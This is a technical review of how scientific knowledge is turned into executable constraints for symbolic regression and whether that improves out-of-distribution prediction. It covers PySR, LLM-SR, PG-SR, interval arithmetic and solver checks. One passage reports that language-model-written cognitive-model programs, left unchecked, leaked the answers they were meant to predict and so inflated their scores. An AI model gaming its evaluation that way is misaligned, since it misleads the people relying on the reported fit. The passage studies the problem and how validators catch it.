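# Domain knowledge as executable constraints in machine-learned scientific models, and its effect on out-of-distribution generalisation

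## Scientific models learned from data and why they fail on new conditions

A scientific model relates measurable quantities, such as the growth rate of bacteria to temperature and acidity, or the stress in a metal bar to how far the bar has stretched. For centuries scientists derived such models from theory, or guessed a formula and adjusted its numbers until it matched their observations. Programs now do much of the guessing by searching for an equation, a short piece of code or a neural network (a flexible function with very many adjustable numbers) that reproduces a table of measurements. The result often fits the table very well but gives absurd answers for a temperature, place or period that the table does not cover.

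Scientists usually know something about a system before they look at the data, for example that bacteria stop growing at lethal temperatures or that mass is conserved. Such a belief is a domain prior. It becomes an executable constraint when someone writes it so that a program can check whether a proposed model violates it. Researchers hope that searching under such constraints will produce models that hold up in new conditions. Judging whether it does requires knowing what an unconstrained search produces. Searches for equations are the best place to look, because people can read the resulting models.

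### Searching for an equation

Ordinary regression starts from a formula chosen by the analyst, such as a straight line, and finds the parameters that best fit the data. Symbolic regression finds both the formula and its parameters, using common operators and functions as building blocks (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021, *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*). The paper stresses that the method is in essence purely data-driven and needs no prior information about the system.

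Most programs store an equation as an expression tree. In the tree for exp(x − 2.146) − 1.808, the top node is a minus sign with two branches. One branch is the constant 1.808, and the other runs through exp to a second minus sign, which branches into x and 2.146. This tree has six nodes, and the number of nodes is a common measure of an equation's complexity. Replacing the two numbers with the unknowns a and b gives the skeleton exp(x − a) − b, a form whose constants are not yet fixed. The search for an equation has a discrete part, finding a good skeleton, and a continuous part, fitting the constants. The continuous part is usually easier.

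The number of possible trees grows so quickly with their size that programs can't try them all, so many use genetic programming, which imitates breeding. *SymTorch* (2026), a paper on turning neural networks into equations, summarises how this works in PySR, a widely used open-source package. PySR begins with several separate populations of equations. It draws a small random group, usually two, from one population and compares their fitness, a number that combines accuracy and complexity. The fittest wins with a set probability; if it doesn't, the next fittest gets the same chance. PySR then alters a copy of the winner by mutation, which changes, adds or removes a node, or by crossover, which swaps branches with another equation. It keeps or discards the altered copy with a probability that depends on its fitness. After a round of these tournaments, PySR may simplify equations (x + x + x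 becomes 3x) and tune their constants. None of these steps uses information about what the variables represent.

A newer approach has a language model write the equations. In *LLM-SR*, Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024) gave the model a simple starting equation and a short description of the problem and its variables (for example, *E. coli* growth rate as a function of population density, substrate, temperature and pH). The model returns four skeletons at a time, written as Python functions with at most ten open constants. A conventional optimiser fits the constants to the data. The program then discards any function that crashes or runs for more than 30 seconds and scores the rest by their negative mean squared error. It stores each function that beats the best score so far, and draws two stored functions as examples for the next prompt. The language model thus replaces mutation and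 crossover, but uses some prior knowledge of what quantities such as growth rate mean. The runs took about 2,500 iterations, compared with more than two million for the conventional programs.

That background knowledge makes the system harder to test. On textbook physics equations, it reached low errors in fewer than 20 iterations, often by reproducing the known formula. Shojaee, Meidani and their colleagues therefore wrote altered problems with extra terms not found in textbooks, and added one set of laboratory measurements.

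### Scoring a model inside and outside its training conditions

Errors in different units do not compare, so the field divides them by the spread of the quantity being predicted. The normalised mean squared error, or NMSE, has this form in *LLM-SRBench*, a benchmark by Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025):

NMSE = Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a measured value, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for it, and ȳ is the mean of the measured values in the test set. A perfect model has an NMSE of 0, a model that always predicts ȳ has an NMSE of 1, and there is no upper limit. Many papers report R² instead, which is 1 − NMSE, so a negative R² means the model did worse than always predicting ȳ. Because the denominator comes from the test data, the same absolute error gives a higher NMSE on a test set that varies less.

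Longer equations can nearly always fit the training data more closely, if only by fitting the noise. Programs such as PySR therefore return the best equation found at each level of complexity, leaving out any that is both more complex and less accurate than another. This set is called the accuracy–complexity front, or Pareto front. A person or a rule must still choose an equation from it. PySR scores each equation by how steeply the logarithm of the error falls per unit of added complexity, which favours the point where a little extra length greatly improves accuracy.

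All of this uses data from one set of conditions. A test is in-distribution (ID) if it uses new data from those same conditions, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it uses conditions that the training data do not cover. OOD tests include several quite different kinds of experiment.

The simplest out-of-distribution test is extrapolation, where the test inputs lie beyond the training range. Another kind withholds one experimental condition. In their LLM-SR experiments, Shojaee and colleagues used pulling tests on an aluminium alloy at six temperatures from 20°C to 300°C and withheld the 200°C data. Because the training data included hotter and colder temperatures, this test is interpolation with respect to temperature. A third kind splits the data by time. For two simulated oscillators, run from time 0 to 50, the same researchers withheld the data from 0 to 20. A damped oscillator tends to swing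 widest at the start, so the early data probably contain positions and velocities that the later data lack, though how many depends on the system. Both simulations started with position and velocity at 0.5. A harder test would start the oscillator from a different state, or change a parameter such as the strength of the driving force, and check whether the equation still holds.

How much accuracy a model loses varies with the test. On the first oscillator, PySR's NMSE rose from 0.0009 in-distribution to 0.31 on the withheld time window, and on the aluminium data it rose from 0.033 to 0.13. On the second oscillator, uDSR, a program that combines neural networks with genetic programming, had a lower error on the withheld window (0.0015) than on the familiar one (0.0032). The label "out-of-distribution" is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a test is or which prior knowledge could help.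 For example, a rule about what happens above the hottest measurement has little to do with a test at 200°C.

### A noisy quadratic

A small example shows how the trouble arises. Fall and Gaba (2026), in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, generated fifty points from the quadratic

y = −1.793 + 0.125x + 0.163x²

for x between −2 and 2, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They ran PySR on the points and tested the equations it returned on x between 3 and 5. The table gives three entries from the front. Its last column, worked out from the equations, shows what each predicts at x = 5, where the true value is 2.9.

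| Equation | Nodes | R² on [−2, 2] | R² on [3, 5] | Prediction at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.579 | 1 | 0.00 | −12.6 | −1.6 |
| exp(x − 2.146) − 1.808 | 6 | 0.82 | −43.1 | 15.5 |
| sin(0.167x + 0.608)(x − 3.148) | 10 | 0.98 | +0.48 | 1.8 |

Fall and Gaba report that PySR selected the exponential. It is a decent approximation inside the training range, but outside that range it does worse than the constant, which ignores x. The ten-node equation is tolerable for x between 3 and 5, but it is not the true law. At x = 10 it gives 5.2 where the quadratic gives 15.8, and soon after x = 15 the sine turns negative and the prediction drops below zero while the true curve keeps climbing. No polynomial reached the Pareto front, even though the quadratic needs only nine nodes when written as a + x(b + cx).

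On the training data, the exponential's error is about seven times that of the other longer equation. PySR's default setting first discards every equation whose error exceeds 1.5 times the lowest on the front, so it would have removed the exponential. The reported equation may have been selected by score alone. The example is therefore better evidence of what a front can contain than of which equation PySR selects by default.

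The training points closest to the unknown region are compatible with both a curve that rises steeply and one that barely bends. Fall and Gaba fitted a local curve to the ten training points nearest x = 2, the basis of a method they propose for re-ranking the front, and got a curvature of −0.14 with a standard deviation of 1.22. The exponential has a curvature of 0.86 there, and the ten-node equation 0.22. Fall and Gaba call the exponential's value inconsistent with the data, but both values lie within one standard deviation of their estimate.

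Fronts like this one are common. Across 100 PySR runs on twenty one-dimensional functions, 22 fronts held both an equation with an OOD R² below −10 and another above 0.5. Loosening the first threshold to below zero raises the count to 57. Fall and Gaba built those functions to bring the problem out, but the counts were even higher, 49 and 80 out of 100, on twenty functions from SRBench, a standard benchmark for symbolic regression. Neither count requires the two equations to fit the training data equally well, so in some of these fronts the equation with the better OOD R² will also have had the lower training error.

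### The 2022 competition

*Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 competition, held during an evolutionary computation conference, that gave a similar task to a larger group of programs. Of the thirteen teams that entered, nine remained after one withdrew, one submitted too late, and the organisers disqualified two whose programs did no better than a straight-line fit. On the extrapolation task, the hidden function was erf(0.22x) + 0.17 sin(5.5x), an S-shaped curve with a small, fast ripple. The programs were trained on noisy data with x from −15 to 15 and tested on x from 15 to 40. Most did badly, often with a negative R² even at the lowest noise level.

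The test is harsher than it looks, because beyond x = 15 the S-curve is flat at 1 and the ripple supplies all the variation in the hidden function. A model that predicts the plateau exactly but omits the ripple scores an R² of about zero, and one that also predicts 0.12 too high scores about −1. Some failures were still genuine. When Fall and Gaba reran the task five times with PySR, R² was between −174 and −177 every time, meaning a typical error of about 1.6 on a quantity that stays near 1.

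de Franca and colleagues give two explanations. Many equations can fit the training range equally well and diverge outside it, and they see no reason to expect a program to choose correctly among them "without any prior information". But none of the programs found a good solution for the training range either; the ones that did best recovered the S-curve and missed the sine. The second explanation is a failure of search, and more knowledge about x > 15 would not obviously have cured it. Anyone who credits a constraint with better extrapolation has to keep the two apart, because a constraint might help by ruling out bad equations or merely by making good ones easier to find.

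De Franca and colleagues cite evidence that equations still extrapolate better than neural networks and gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. The ambiguity affects other learned models too: several models can predict equally well yet differ in kind, and their number grows with the noise. Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), who train neural networks on quantum experiments in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, call this the Rashomon effect.

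The same problem occurs with real materials. Kronberger and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Versino and others, who used genetic programming to model how copper deforms under load. Given only the measurements, the program met the physical requirements unpredictably, and the data were not enough to guide it to a formula that was both accurate and physically possible. Some later work calls a formula that fits the data but violates known science a pseudo-equation. Its training error does not reveal the fault, though a metallurgist might reject it on sight, using knowledge that was not in the data. Can a program use that knowledge too, and does the resulting model predict better where there were no measurements?

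## Writing scientific knowledge as a test a program can run

A metallurgist who rejects a formula on sight does so by comparing it with facts about metals, such as that a bar that has hardly stretched carries almost no stress and that a hot bar is softer than a cold one. A program can make the same comparison, but someone must first decide what to compute from the candidate model, over which conditions, and how large a deviation to tolerate. Scientists usually leave these choices unstated, but whether the test accepts the true law can depend on them.

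### Limits on values and slopes

Kronberger and colleagues put a large family of rules into one form:

s · Op(f)(x) − c ≤ 0 for every x in S

Here f is the candidate model and x is its inputs. Op either leaves f unchanged or takes a partial derivative, the rate at which f changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. The sign s is +1 or −1, c is a threshold, and S is a region, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input. Rules of this form are called shape constraints, and a candidate is feasible if none of the expressions is positive anywhere in S.

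| Knowledge | Test over S |
|---|---|
| f is never negative | −f ≤ 0 |
| f never exceeds 5 | f − 5 ≤ 0 |
| f never falls as x rises | −∂f/∂x ≤ 0 |
| f bends upwards (convex) | −∂²f/∂x² ≤ 0 |
| f bends downwards (concave) | ∂²f/∂x² ≤ 0 |

The equations that PySR found for the noisy quadratic show that two rules can both be true of the underlying curve and yet accept different equations. If an expert who knows that the curve is convex requires convexity for x from −2 to 5, the exponential passes because it bends upwards everywhere. The ten-node equation, which predicts far better beyond the training range, fails because its second derivative is slightly negative from about x = 4.9 (−0.009 at x = 5). A rule that the second derivative must not exceed 1 has the opposite effect if S is wide enough. The exponential's second derivative is 0.86 at x = 2 and 17 at x = 5, so it passes if S stops at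 the edge of the training data and fails if S extends to 5.

A fixed value, such as zero growth when there are no bacteria, can be written as two rules, f ≤ 0 and f ≥ 0, on a region containing only b = 0. In practice the programmer allows a small tolerance. Behaviour at infinity is harder to test because S is bounded. A program can try one very large input, which may not be large enough, or a computer algebra system, software that manipulates formulas symbolically, can work out the limit. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) describes such a system attached to two symbolic regression programs. Checking every expression symbolically increased the amount of computation about tenfold.

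### Optima, symmetries, units and conservation

A bacterial species grows fastest at one temperature. If an expert knows that it is 37°C, two shape constraints are enough: growth rises with temperature below 37°C and falls above it. If the peak temperature is unknown, the program can hold the other inputs fixed, predict growth along a grid of temperatures, and check that the predictions switch from rising to falling exactly once.

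A symmetry constraint relates the model's outputs at two points, which the form above cannot express. *Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge* (2020) includes odd symmetry, f(−x) = −f(x), and symmetry between inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₂, x₁). For example, the gravitational force between two bodies stays the same when their masses are swapped. The program evaluates the candidate at both points and compares the outputs.

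Conservation laws constrain several predictions jointly. *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints* (2023) mentions them among the constraints that chemical engineers may need. If substance A turns into substance B one for one in a closed vessel, the two predicted rates must add up to zero. For a frictionless pendulum, a program can run the candidate forward in time and measure how far the total energy drifts. At an equilibrium concentration, the predicted rate must be zero. If the equilibrium is stable, the rate must also be positive just below that concentration and negative just above it, so that the system returns after a disturbance.

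A unit check needs no numerical values because it works through the expression tree. Two terms can be added only if they have the same units, and the input of an exponential must have none. If T is a temperature, exp(T) fails and exp(T/θ) passes, as long as θ is a constant with the same units as T. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) describes a system that works out the units of each derived variable by fixed rules and gives them to PySR as constraints. The check excludes few expressions if every free constant can take whatever units make the expression consistent.

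An expert may also know which variables belong in the equation. *ALDER* (2026) describes a system that discovers laws by experimenting, using a grammar that lists the permitted variables and operators. Searching a finished equation for forbidden variable names is quick, but it can wrongly reject an equation that contains t − t, which does not depend on time. It is safer to change t and check whether the prediction changes. *Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models* (2023) warns that experts may find it hard to specify reliable bans on particular operators or combinations of functions, because nested functions are sometimes useful.

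### From a principle to a checker

Someone has to write this knowledge down again for each problem. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression*, divide the work between a language model and human experts. Their system, PG-SR, searches much as LLM-SR does but adds a constraint checker. To build the checker, the language model first generates candidate principles from the problem description. Experts compare these with statistics from the training data and decide which to keep. The language model then turns the selected principles into a Python program.

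Some of the rules in the middle step are domain priors only in a loose sense, because they draw on the training data. For a chemical reaction, for instance, the equilibrium concentration comes from the measured concentration curves. Such a rule may make the search more stable when the data are noisy, but it adds less outside knowledge than a textbook fact would.

For the *E. coli* problem, Xiao and colleagues print both the conversation and the checker. The checker receives the population b, the nutrient concentration s, the temperature, the pH and the predicted growth rate db. It first fails any candidate that gives db above 0.000001 when b is exactly 0, which catches bacteria that appear from nothing. The written constraint requires db = 0, but this check does not catch a population of zero that shrinks. It also does nothing unless someone supplies a test point with b = 0.

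The next rule, on lethal conditions, fails a candidate if db is 0.000001 or more when the temperature is above 100°C or the pH is below 1 or above 13. The rule changed as it was turned into code. The language model had proposed that growth must be negative under extreme conditions, and the expert replied that it drops to zero. The written constraint requires zero or less, while the code also allows a tiny positive value, which is sensible because computers round numbers. The cut-offs matter more, because a candidate that predicts rapid growth at 95°C passes, and the rule has no lower limit on temperature.

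The checker then calls a helper function, `unimodal`, once for temperature and once for pH, to confirm that each response has a single peak. Xiao and colleagues do not print the helper. The printed call passes it only the temperature or the pH, which is not enough to count the peaks in a prediction. The program ends with a placeholder for other constraints. The written list includes one more that would fit there, that growth falls more sharply on the hot side of the peak than on the cold side. The printed program is evidently a sketch of the checker rather than the code that ran.

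Even a sketch of a checker is easier to correct than a language model's judgement. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), on formulas for how materials deform, describes a "Creator" model that writes the code and an "Inspector" model that checks it against nine physical constraints. The Inspector can assess properties that are hard to test numerically, but nobody can trace a wrong verdict to a line of code. An expert who reads the *E. coli* checker can see that 100°C is too high and change the number.

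### Five problems and their rules

Besides *E. coli*, PG-SR has rules for the aluminium measurements and three simulated systems. Xiao and colleagues list them in words:

| Problem | Constraints |
|---|---|
| *E. coli* growth | Growth depends on population, nutrient, temperature and pH; none without bacteria; zero or negative in lethal conditions; one peak each in temperature and pH; sharper fall on the hot side |
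| Aluminium bar | Stress depends on strain (relative stretch) and temperature; near zero at small strain; rises through the elastic and early plastic stages; lower when hot; output always finite |
| Chemical reaction | Rate depends on concentration A and time; zero at equilibrium; system moves towards equilibrium from anywhere; rate not negative at A = 0; equation must be nonlinear |
| Oscillator 1 | Acceleration depends on position and velocity but not on time; a force restores equilibrium; damping opposes velocity; nonlinear; motion stays bounded |
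| Oscillator 2 | As above, but acceleration depends on time through a bounded driving force, and the restoring force is stronger on one side |

The entries vary widely in strength. "Output always finite" is a basic check on a program and contains no information about aluminium. "Must be nonlinear" excludes only the simplest equations. The equilibrium rule is stronger because it requires the equation to be consistent with a particular value.

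Several of the checks are also statistical. Because the aluminium measurements are noisy, Xiao and colleagues check the overall trend in stress rather than requiring it to rise from each point to the next. They do the same for Oscillator 1 when they add noise to its data. However, they print only the *E. coli* checker. For the other four problems, they give the rule in words but not the region where it applies or its tolerance.

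### Do the true laws pass?

Xiao and colleagues' mathematical argument for PG-SR assumes that the true law satisfies every constraint, and a constraint that rejects the true law is worse than none. The paper prints the equations behind four of its five data sets, so anyone can test the assumption on those four, but it does not report such a test. The results below come from putting numbers into those equations.

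The reaction passes easily. Its law is

dA/dt = −0.1899A² + 0.4598A² / (0.7498A⁴ + 1)

The two terms cancel near A = 1.17. At A = 0.5 the rate is +0.06 and at A = 2 it is −0.62, so the concentration moves towards 1.17 from both sides. The one exception is A = 0, where the rate is also zero and the reaction never starts, so a checker that tests for movement towards equilibrium "from anywhere" has to exclude that point.

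PG-SR's equation for this reaction looks nothing like the true one. It multiplies (0.4579 − 0.1417eᴬ) by A raised to a power that is itself a tower of powers. The bracket is also zero at A = 1.17, so the equation passes the equilibrium rule just as the true law does. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* reports the same problem with formulas for how gases stick to surfaces, where several distinct equations fitted about equally well and obeyed the constraints to a similar degree. *ALDER* accordingly treats a pass as support for an equation's predictions within the tested conditions, not as proof that the equation is the true law.

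Oscillator 1 is less straightforward. With position x and velocity v, its acceleration is

0.8 sin(x) − 0.5v³ − 0.2x³ − 0.5xv − x cos(x)

The terms that contain velocity add up to −0.5v(v² + x). At x = −0.5 and v = 0.5 this equals +0.06, a push in the direction of motion. A test that required damping to oppose velocity at every point would reject the true law there, and at every other moving state where x is below −v². The oscillator passes through such states whenever it turns round on the negative side, because its speed falls to zero while x is still negative. Oscillator 2 has a similar pair of terms and would fail the test at the same point by a wider margin (+0.19).

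The rule still describes the motion as a whole fairly well. The −0.5xv term brakes the oscillator on the positive side and drives it on the negative side, which roughly cancels over a full swing. The −0.5v³ term always brakes, so the swings shrink. The law would therefore pass a test that simulates the candidate and checks that successive swings get smaller. PG-SR's checker probably uses a similar test or is lenient in some other way, since the equation PG-SR found for Oscillator 1 contains both −0.5xv and −0.5v³. The restoring-force rule has a similar weakness. At zero velocity, the true law pushes the oscillator slightly away from the centre when x is between about 1.39 and 1.90 on either side, so whether it passes a pointwise test depends on how far from the centre the test extends.

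In the *E. coli* law the trouble comes at extreme pH. The law multiplies several factors, two of which depend on pH:

exp(−|pH − pH_opt|) · sin²(π(pH − pH_min) / (pH_max − pH_min))

This gives a single peak between pH_min and pH_max, as the rule requires. But sin² is periodic, so beyond either limit growth becomes positive again and forms a second, lower hump. Xiao and colleagues do not give the constants, so this illustration uses 4, 7 and 9 for the minimum, optimum and maximum. Predicted growth at pH 0.5 is then about a thousandth of growth at pH 7, which exceeds the checker's tolerance of 0.000001 whenever growth at pH 7 is above roughly 0.001. The law also fails the single-peak rule if the test covers the whole pH scale.

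Biology supports the rule here. The law is one of the altered problems that Shojaee and colleagues wrote, and they chose its pH term for its behaviour between the limits. A candidate that correctly predicts no growth at pH 0.5 would lose a little accuracy if a test set built from this law included that pH. PG-SR's own equation has a different defect. Its pH factor is (1 − |pH − 7|/6.42) raised to the power 6.5. Below pH 0.58 the bracket is negative, so the result is not a real number. Python's usual numerical library returns "not a number", and testing whether that is at least 0.000001 gives false, so the printed rule about lethal conditions would let the equation through.

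### Causal order in models of human choice

A candidate can be invalid for reasons unrelated to the shape of a curve, such as using the answers it is meant to predict. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) search for programs that predict people's decisions. In their planning task, 548 people made two choices in each of 200 trials, and some choices earned a reward. A candidate program receives a person's whole record and returns the probability of each choice. The record includes the choices the program has to predict, so a program can score well by using them.

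A component called the Validator checks each program for four faults before the system fits it to the data. It requires the same inputs to give the same outputs, which rules out random numbers. It rejects programs in which the probability of a choice depends on the choice itself, such as one that added a bonus to the option the person had picked and then computed how likely the person was to pick it. It corrupts the data after a randomly chosen trial and checks that the prediction for that trial stays the same, which detects programs that use later events. It also bans negative positions in a list, because Python reads position -1 as the last entry, and a program that looks up the previous choice on trial 1 would get the person's final choice.

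The prompt already prohibited the use of random numbers, current choices and future rewards. Even so, when Kwon and colleagues switched the Validator off, up to 17.8% of the accepted candidates gave varying outputs and up to 2.5% used the choice they were supposed to predict, though none used future data. Of the 1,000 candidates that GeCCo, an earlier system without these checks, produced for the planning task, 105 used the current choice and 56 used future data. In each of three tasks, two of GeCCo's five final models were invalid, some because they used people's responses and others because they calculated their own score wrongly.

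Dropping the checks can make the results look better. Kwon and colleagues score models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines fit with a penalty for extra parameters; lower is better. In searches that started from a simple learning model and did not prune redundant parameters, the mean BIC over five runs was 218 with the Validator and 158 without it. One run without it reached 37. Each person's score covers 200 choices, so a BIC of 37 means the model typically gave the option the person chose a probability above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for models that passed the checks. Overfitting is unlikely to explain so large a gain, because the scores come from people whose data were not used in the search. Kwon and colleagues suspect that violations make the scores misleadingly good, but they report violation rates for all accepted candidates and not for each run's winner,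 so the link is not certain. Testing on new people does not expose such violations, because the program receives their choices as well. In searches that started from a more elaborate learning model, again without pruning, removing the Validator made almost no difference (222 with it, 225 without).

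## Checking whether a candidate model passes

A rule such as "growth rises with temperature below 37°C" covers infinitely many temperatures, so no program can try them all. To be sure that a model's output never falls as an input rises, a program has to find the smallest slope anywhere in the region and confirm that it is not negative. Haider, de Franca and colleagues (2021) point out in *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* that this search is often NP-hard for nonlinear models. This means no known method is sure to finish quickly as the problem grows. Constraint checkers therefore either approximate the answer or handle only certain kinds of equation.

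A small equation is enough to compare them:

f(x) = x / (1 + x), for x from 0 to 2

If x is the pressure of a gas, this is the Langmuir isotherm (a standard formula for how much gas sticks to a surface) with its constants set to 1. It rises steadily from 0 to 2/3, so a checker should accept the rule that f increases with x.

### Trying many points

The easiest approach is to compute the slope at a finite set of points. The slope of f is 1 at x = 0, 0.25 at x = 1 and 0.11 at x = 2, and it is positive everywhere in between, so f passes however many points the program tries. A single negative slope would prove a violation, but a pass doesn't prove that a model satisfies the constraint, because its slope could be negative between the points. Kronberger and colleagues call such checks optimistic. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (2022) also notes that a sampling check can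 accept a model that violates the constraint, though any model it rejects is certain to violate it.

More points help, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. In *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression With Formal Constraints*, Błądek and Krawiec (2022) used grids with 41 values for one input, 11 per input for two inputs and 7 per input for three. For six inputs they used 1,024 points, or only about three values per input. Points can also be chosen at random, and Kronberger and colleagues tested their finished models at a million random points. If a violation occupies a millionth of the region, a million random points will all miss it 37% of the time. With five inputs, a violation of that size can span 6% of each input's range.

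A program that checks only the slope at each point can miss a drop in the function. The function g(x) = 1/(1.5 − x) has the slope 1/(1.5 − x)², which is positive wherever it exists, so g passes a slope test at almost any set of points. But g rises to infinity just below x = 1.5 and restarts from minus infinity just above it, so g(1.4) is 10 and g(1.6) is −10. Comparing predictions at neighbouring points reveals the drop. Such functions also occur in practice. When Kronberger and colleagues modelled the friction of clutch-like plates, many of the equations found without constraints diverged at temperatures near zero.

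### Bounding a whole range at once

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If u lies in [a, b] and v lies in [c, d], then u + v lies in [a + c, b + d] and u − v lies in [a − d, b − c]. Multiplication, division and the common functions have similar rules. To test whether a model never decreases as an input rises, the checker derives a formula for the slope with respect to that input, replaces each input with its permitted range, and works up the expression tree to get a range for the slope. If the lower end of that range is zero or more, the model cannot decrease anywhere within the permitted input ranges.

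This check makes the opposite error to sampling. An accepted model is certain to comply, but the computed range can be wider than the true one, so the checker may reject a good model. The equation for gas on a surface shows how. By the quotient rule, its slope is

f′(x) = ((1 + x) − x) / (1 + x)²

For x in [0, 2], 1 + x lies in [1, 3]. Subtracting [0, 2] gives [1 − 2, 3 − 0], or [−1, 3]. The denominator lies in [1, 9], so the computed range for the slope is also [−1, 3]. Because the lower end is negative, the checker rejects f, although its true slope is never below 0.11.

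The fault is that interval arithmetic treats the two x's in the numerator as if they could differ. A value of −1 would require the first x to be 0 while the second is 2. Mathematicians call this the dependency problem, and even x − x suffers from it: the result on [0, 2] is [−2, 2] instead of 0. One remedy is to split the range and check each piece:

| Range of x | Range of 1 + x | Range of (1 + x) − x | Verdict |
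|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | [1, 3] | [−1, 3] | Rejected |
| [0, 1] | [1, 2] | [0, 2] | Accepted |
| [1, 2] | [2, 3] | [0, 2] | Accepted |

A piece of width w gives the numerator the range [1 − w, 1 + w], so here any piece no wider than 1 is narrow enough. With several inputs, the numbers of pieces multiply, so halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes to check, and cutting each into thirds gives 243.

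Simplifying the derivative first also works, because its numerator reduces to 1, which puts the slope in [1/9, 1]. The result of the check therefore depends on how the search wrote the equation. Written as 1 − 1/(1 + x), the same function contains x only once and passes without any splitting.

Kronberger and colleagues suggest recursive splitting or affine arithmetic for future work. Affine arithmetic tracks which input each uncertainty comes from. For example, x on [0, 2] becomes 1 + e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Then (1 + x) − x becomes (2 + e) − (1 + e), and the two e's cancel, leaving exactly 1.

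Overly wide ranges also distort checks that return a degree of violation. Haider and colleagues measure how far the computed range extends past the permitted one. By that measure, f violates the rule by 1, even though f satisfies it.

Haider and colleagues note that a single pass of interval arithmetic takes less computation than calculating the model's error on the data. But the program must also derive a formula for every slope it checks in every candidate. In experiments by Kronberger and colleagues, run time rose about fivefold for ordinary tree-based genetic programming but only doubled for the interaction-transformation algorithm, which restricts equations to weighted sums of simple terms that are easy to differentiate. Most of their data sets had only 100 training points. The slowdown was smaller on larger data sets, where calculating the error takes up more of the run time.

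The guarantee covers only the exact equation that the program checked. One of the algorithms Haider and colleagues tested rescaled its equations after the check, and on the noisiest data 12.2% of its final models broke a constraint. The version that rejected violators and did not rescale equations after the check produced no models that broke a constraint.

### Proof or counterexample

A satisfiability solver takes logical statements about unknown numbers and tries either to find numbers that make them all true or to prove that none exist. Błądek and Krawiec (2019), in *Solving Symbolic Regression Problems with Formal Constraints*, use one to look for constraint violations. For the gas equation, the solver would search for two numbers x < z in [0, 2] such that f(z) ≤ f(x). The difference f(z) − f(x) equals (z − x)/((1 + x)(1 + z)), which is always positive, so no such pair exists. The solver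 would return "unsatisfiable", which proves that f increases on this interval. For g, it could return 1.4 and 1.6, a counterexample that can be checked by hand.

The running example is the combined resistance of two resistors connected in parallel, which stays the same if the resistors swap places. With a solver, an experimenter writes this symmetry once, as f(r₁, r₂) = f(r₂, r₁), and it applies to all pairs. Adding a mirrored copy of every measurement to the data instead would double the work of testing each candidate and enforce the symmetry only at the measured pairs.

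Counterexamples can also guide the search. In the later paper, Błądek and Krawiec collect them in a loop. Suppose the rules are symmetry and that the combined resistance never exceeds either resistor. The true law is r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂). The loop then runs as follows:

1. Genetic programming proposes a candidate, say (r₁ + r₂)/4. The program measures its error on the training data and tests it on any counterexamples already stored.
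2. The candidate goes to the solver only if it passes enough of these tests. In the strictest setting it must pass all of them, where a prediction within 5% of the measured value counts as a pass. This candidate qualifies if, in every training pair, the larger resistor is at most 1.5 times the smaller.
3. The solver looks for positive resistances that break a rule. The candidate is symmetric, but for resistors of 1 and 4 ohms it predicts 1.25 ohms, which is more than the smaller one.
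4. The program stores the pair (1, 4) as a test without a target value. The rules limit the answer there but do not supply it.
5. From the next generation on, any candidate that predicts more than 1 ohm for that pair fails the test.
6. If the solver finds no violation, the candidate provably obeys the rules, but the search continues because another equation may fit better. It stops when the error on a separate validation set has not improved for 25 generations.

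In this example the training data could never have exposed the fault, because the candidate breaks the rule only when one resistance is more than three times the other. Still, the loop doesn't guarantee a compliant result, because it returns the equation with the lowest validation error, whether or not that equation has been proved to follow the rules. Even the most compliant variant met all the rules in only 42% of runs on average.

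Proving that a model satisfies a rule is also of little use if wrong models satisfy it too. In the 2019 experiments on the law of gravity, about half of the successful equations always predicted a force of zero. This prediction satisfies the rules that the force must be symmetric in the two masses and never negative, and it fit the data closely enough because the gravitational constant is so small. Requiring the force to increase strictly with mass excludes this answer.

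The solvers that Błądek and Krawiec used could handle addition, subtraction, multiplication and division but not exponentials, logarithms or trigonometric functions. Of the four simulated laws in the tests of PG-SR, these solvers could check only the chemical reaction, because the *E. coli* law and both oscillators contain functions they can't handle. When Błądek and Krawiec compared their equations with other kinds of model, they had to use grid points instead.

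The solver took up about 10% of the run time when a candidate had to pass every test first, 30% when passing three-quarters of the tests was enough, and up to 90% in a variant that sent every candidate to the solver for each rule. Some rules also take much longer to verify than others. Each of the 2019 runs was limited to 30 minutes, so slower rules left less time for the search.

### Using the algebra of the equation

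A computer algebra system can compute limits and derivatives exactly. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* uses the Python library SymPy to check expressions for the amount of gas that sticks to a surface against three rules: the amount is zero at zero pressure, its slope there is positive and finite, and it never falls as pressure rises. Checking the first two rules requires only a limit and a derivative at zero pressure. For x/(1 + x), where x is pressure, these are 0 and 1, so the expression passes both checks.

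The third rule was harder to program. SymPy's built-in test rejects functions such as x³, which levels off at x = 0 but never falls. The replacement test finds every point where the slope is zero and checks the sign of the slope on each side of those points. The slope of x³ is positive on both sides of zero, so it passes.

If a check exceeds its time limit, the program counts it as a failure. A complicated equation can therefore fail because the algebra takes too long, even if the equation satisfies the rules. The tenfold slowdown remained even though the program stored results for equations it had already checked. Checking only the finished equations would be much faster, but then the rules could not influence the search.

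Polynomials allow another kind of proof. A sum of squares can never be negative, so a program can show that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as one. Take the cubic x³/3 − x² + 2x. Its slope is

x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1

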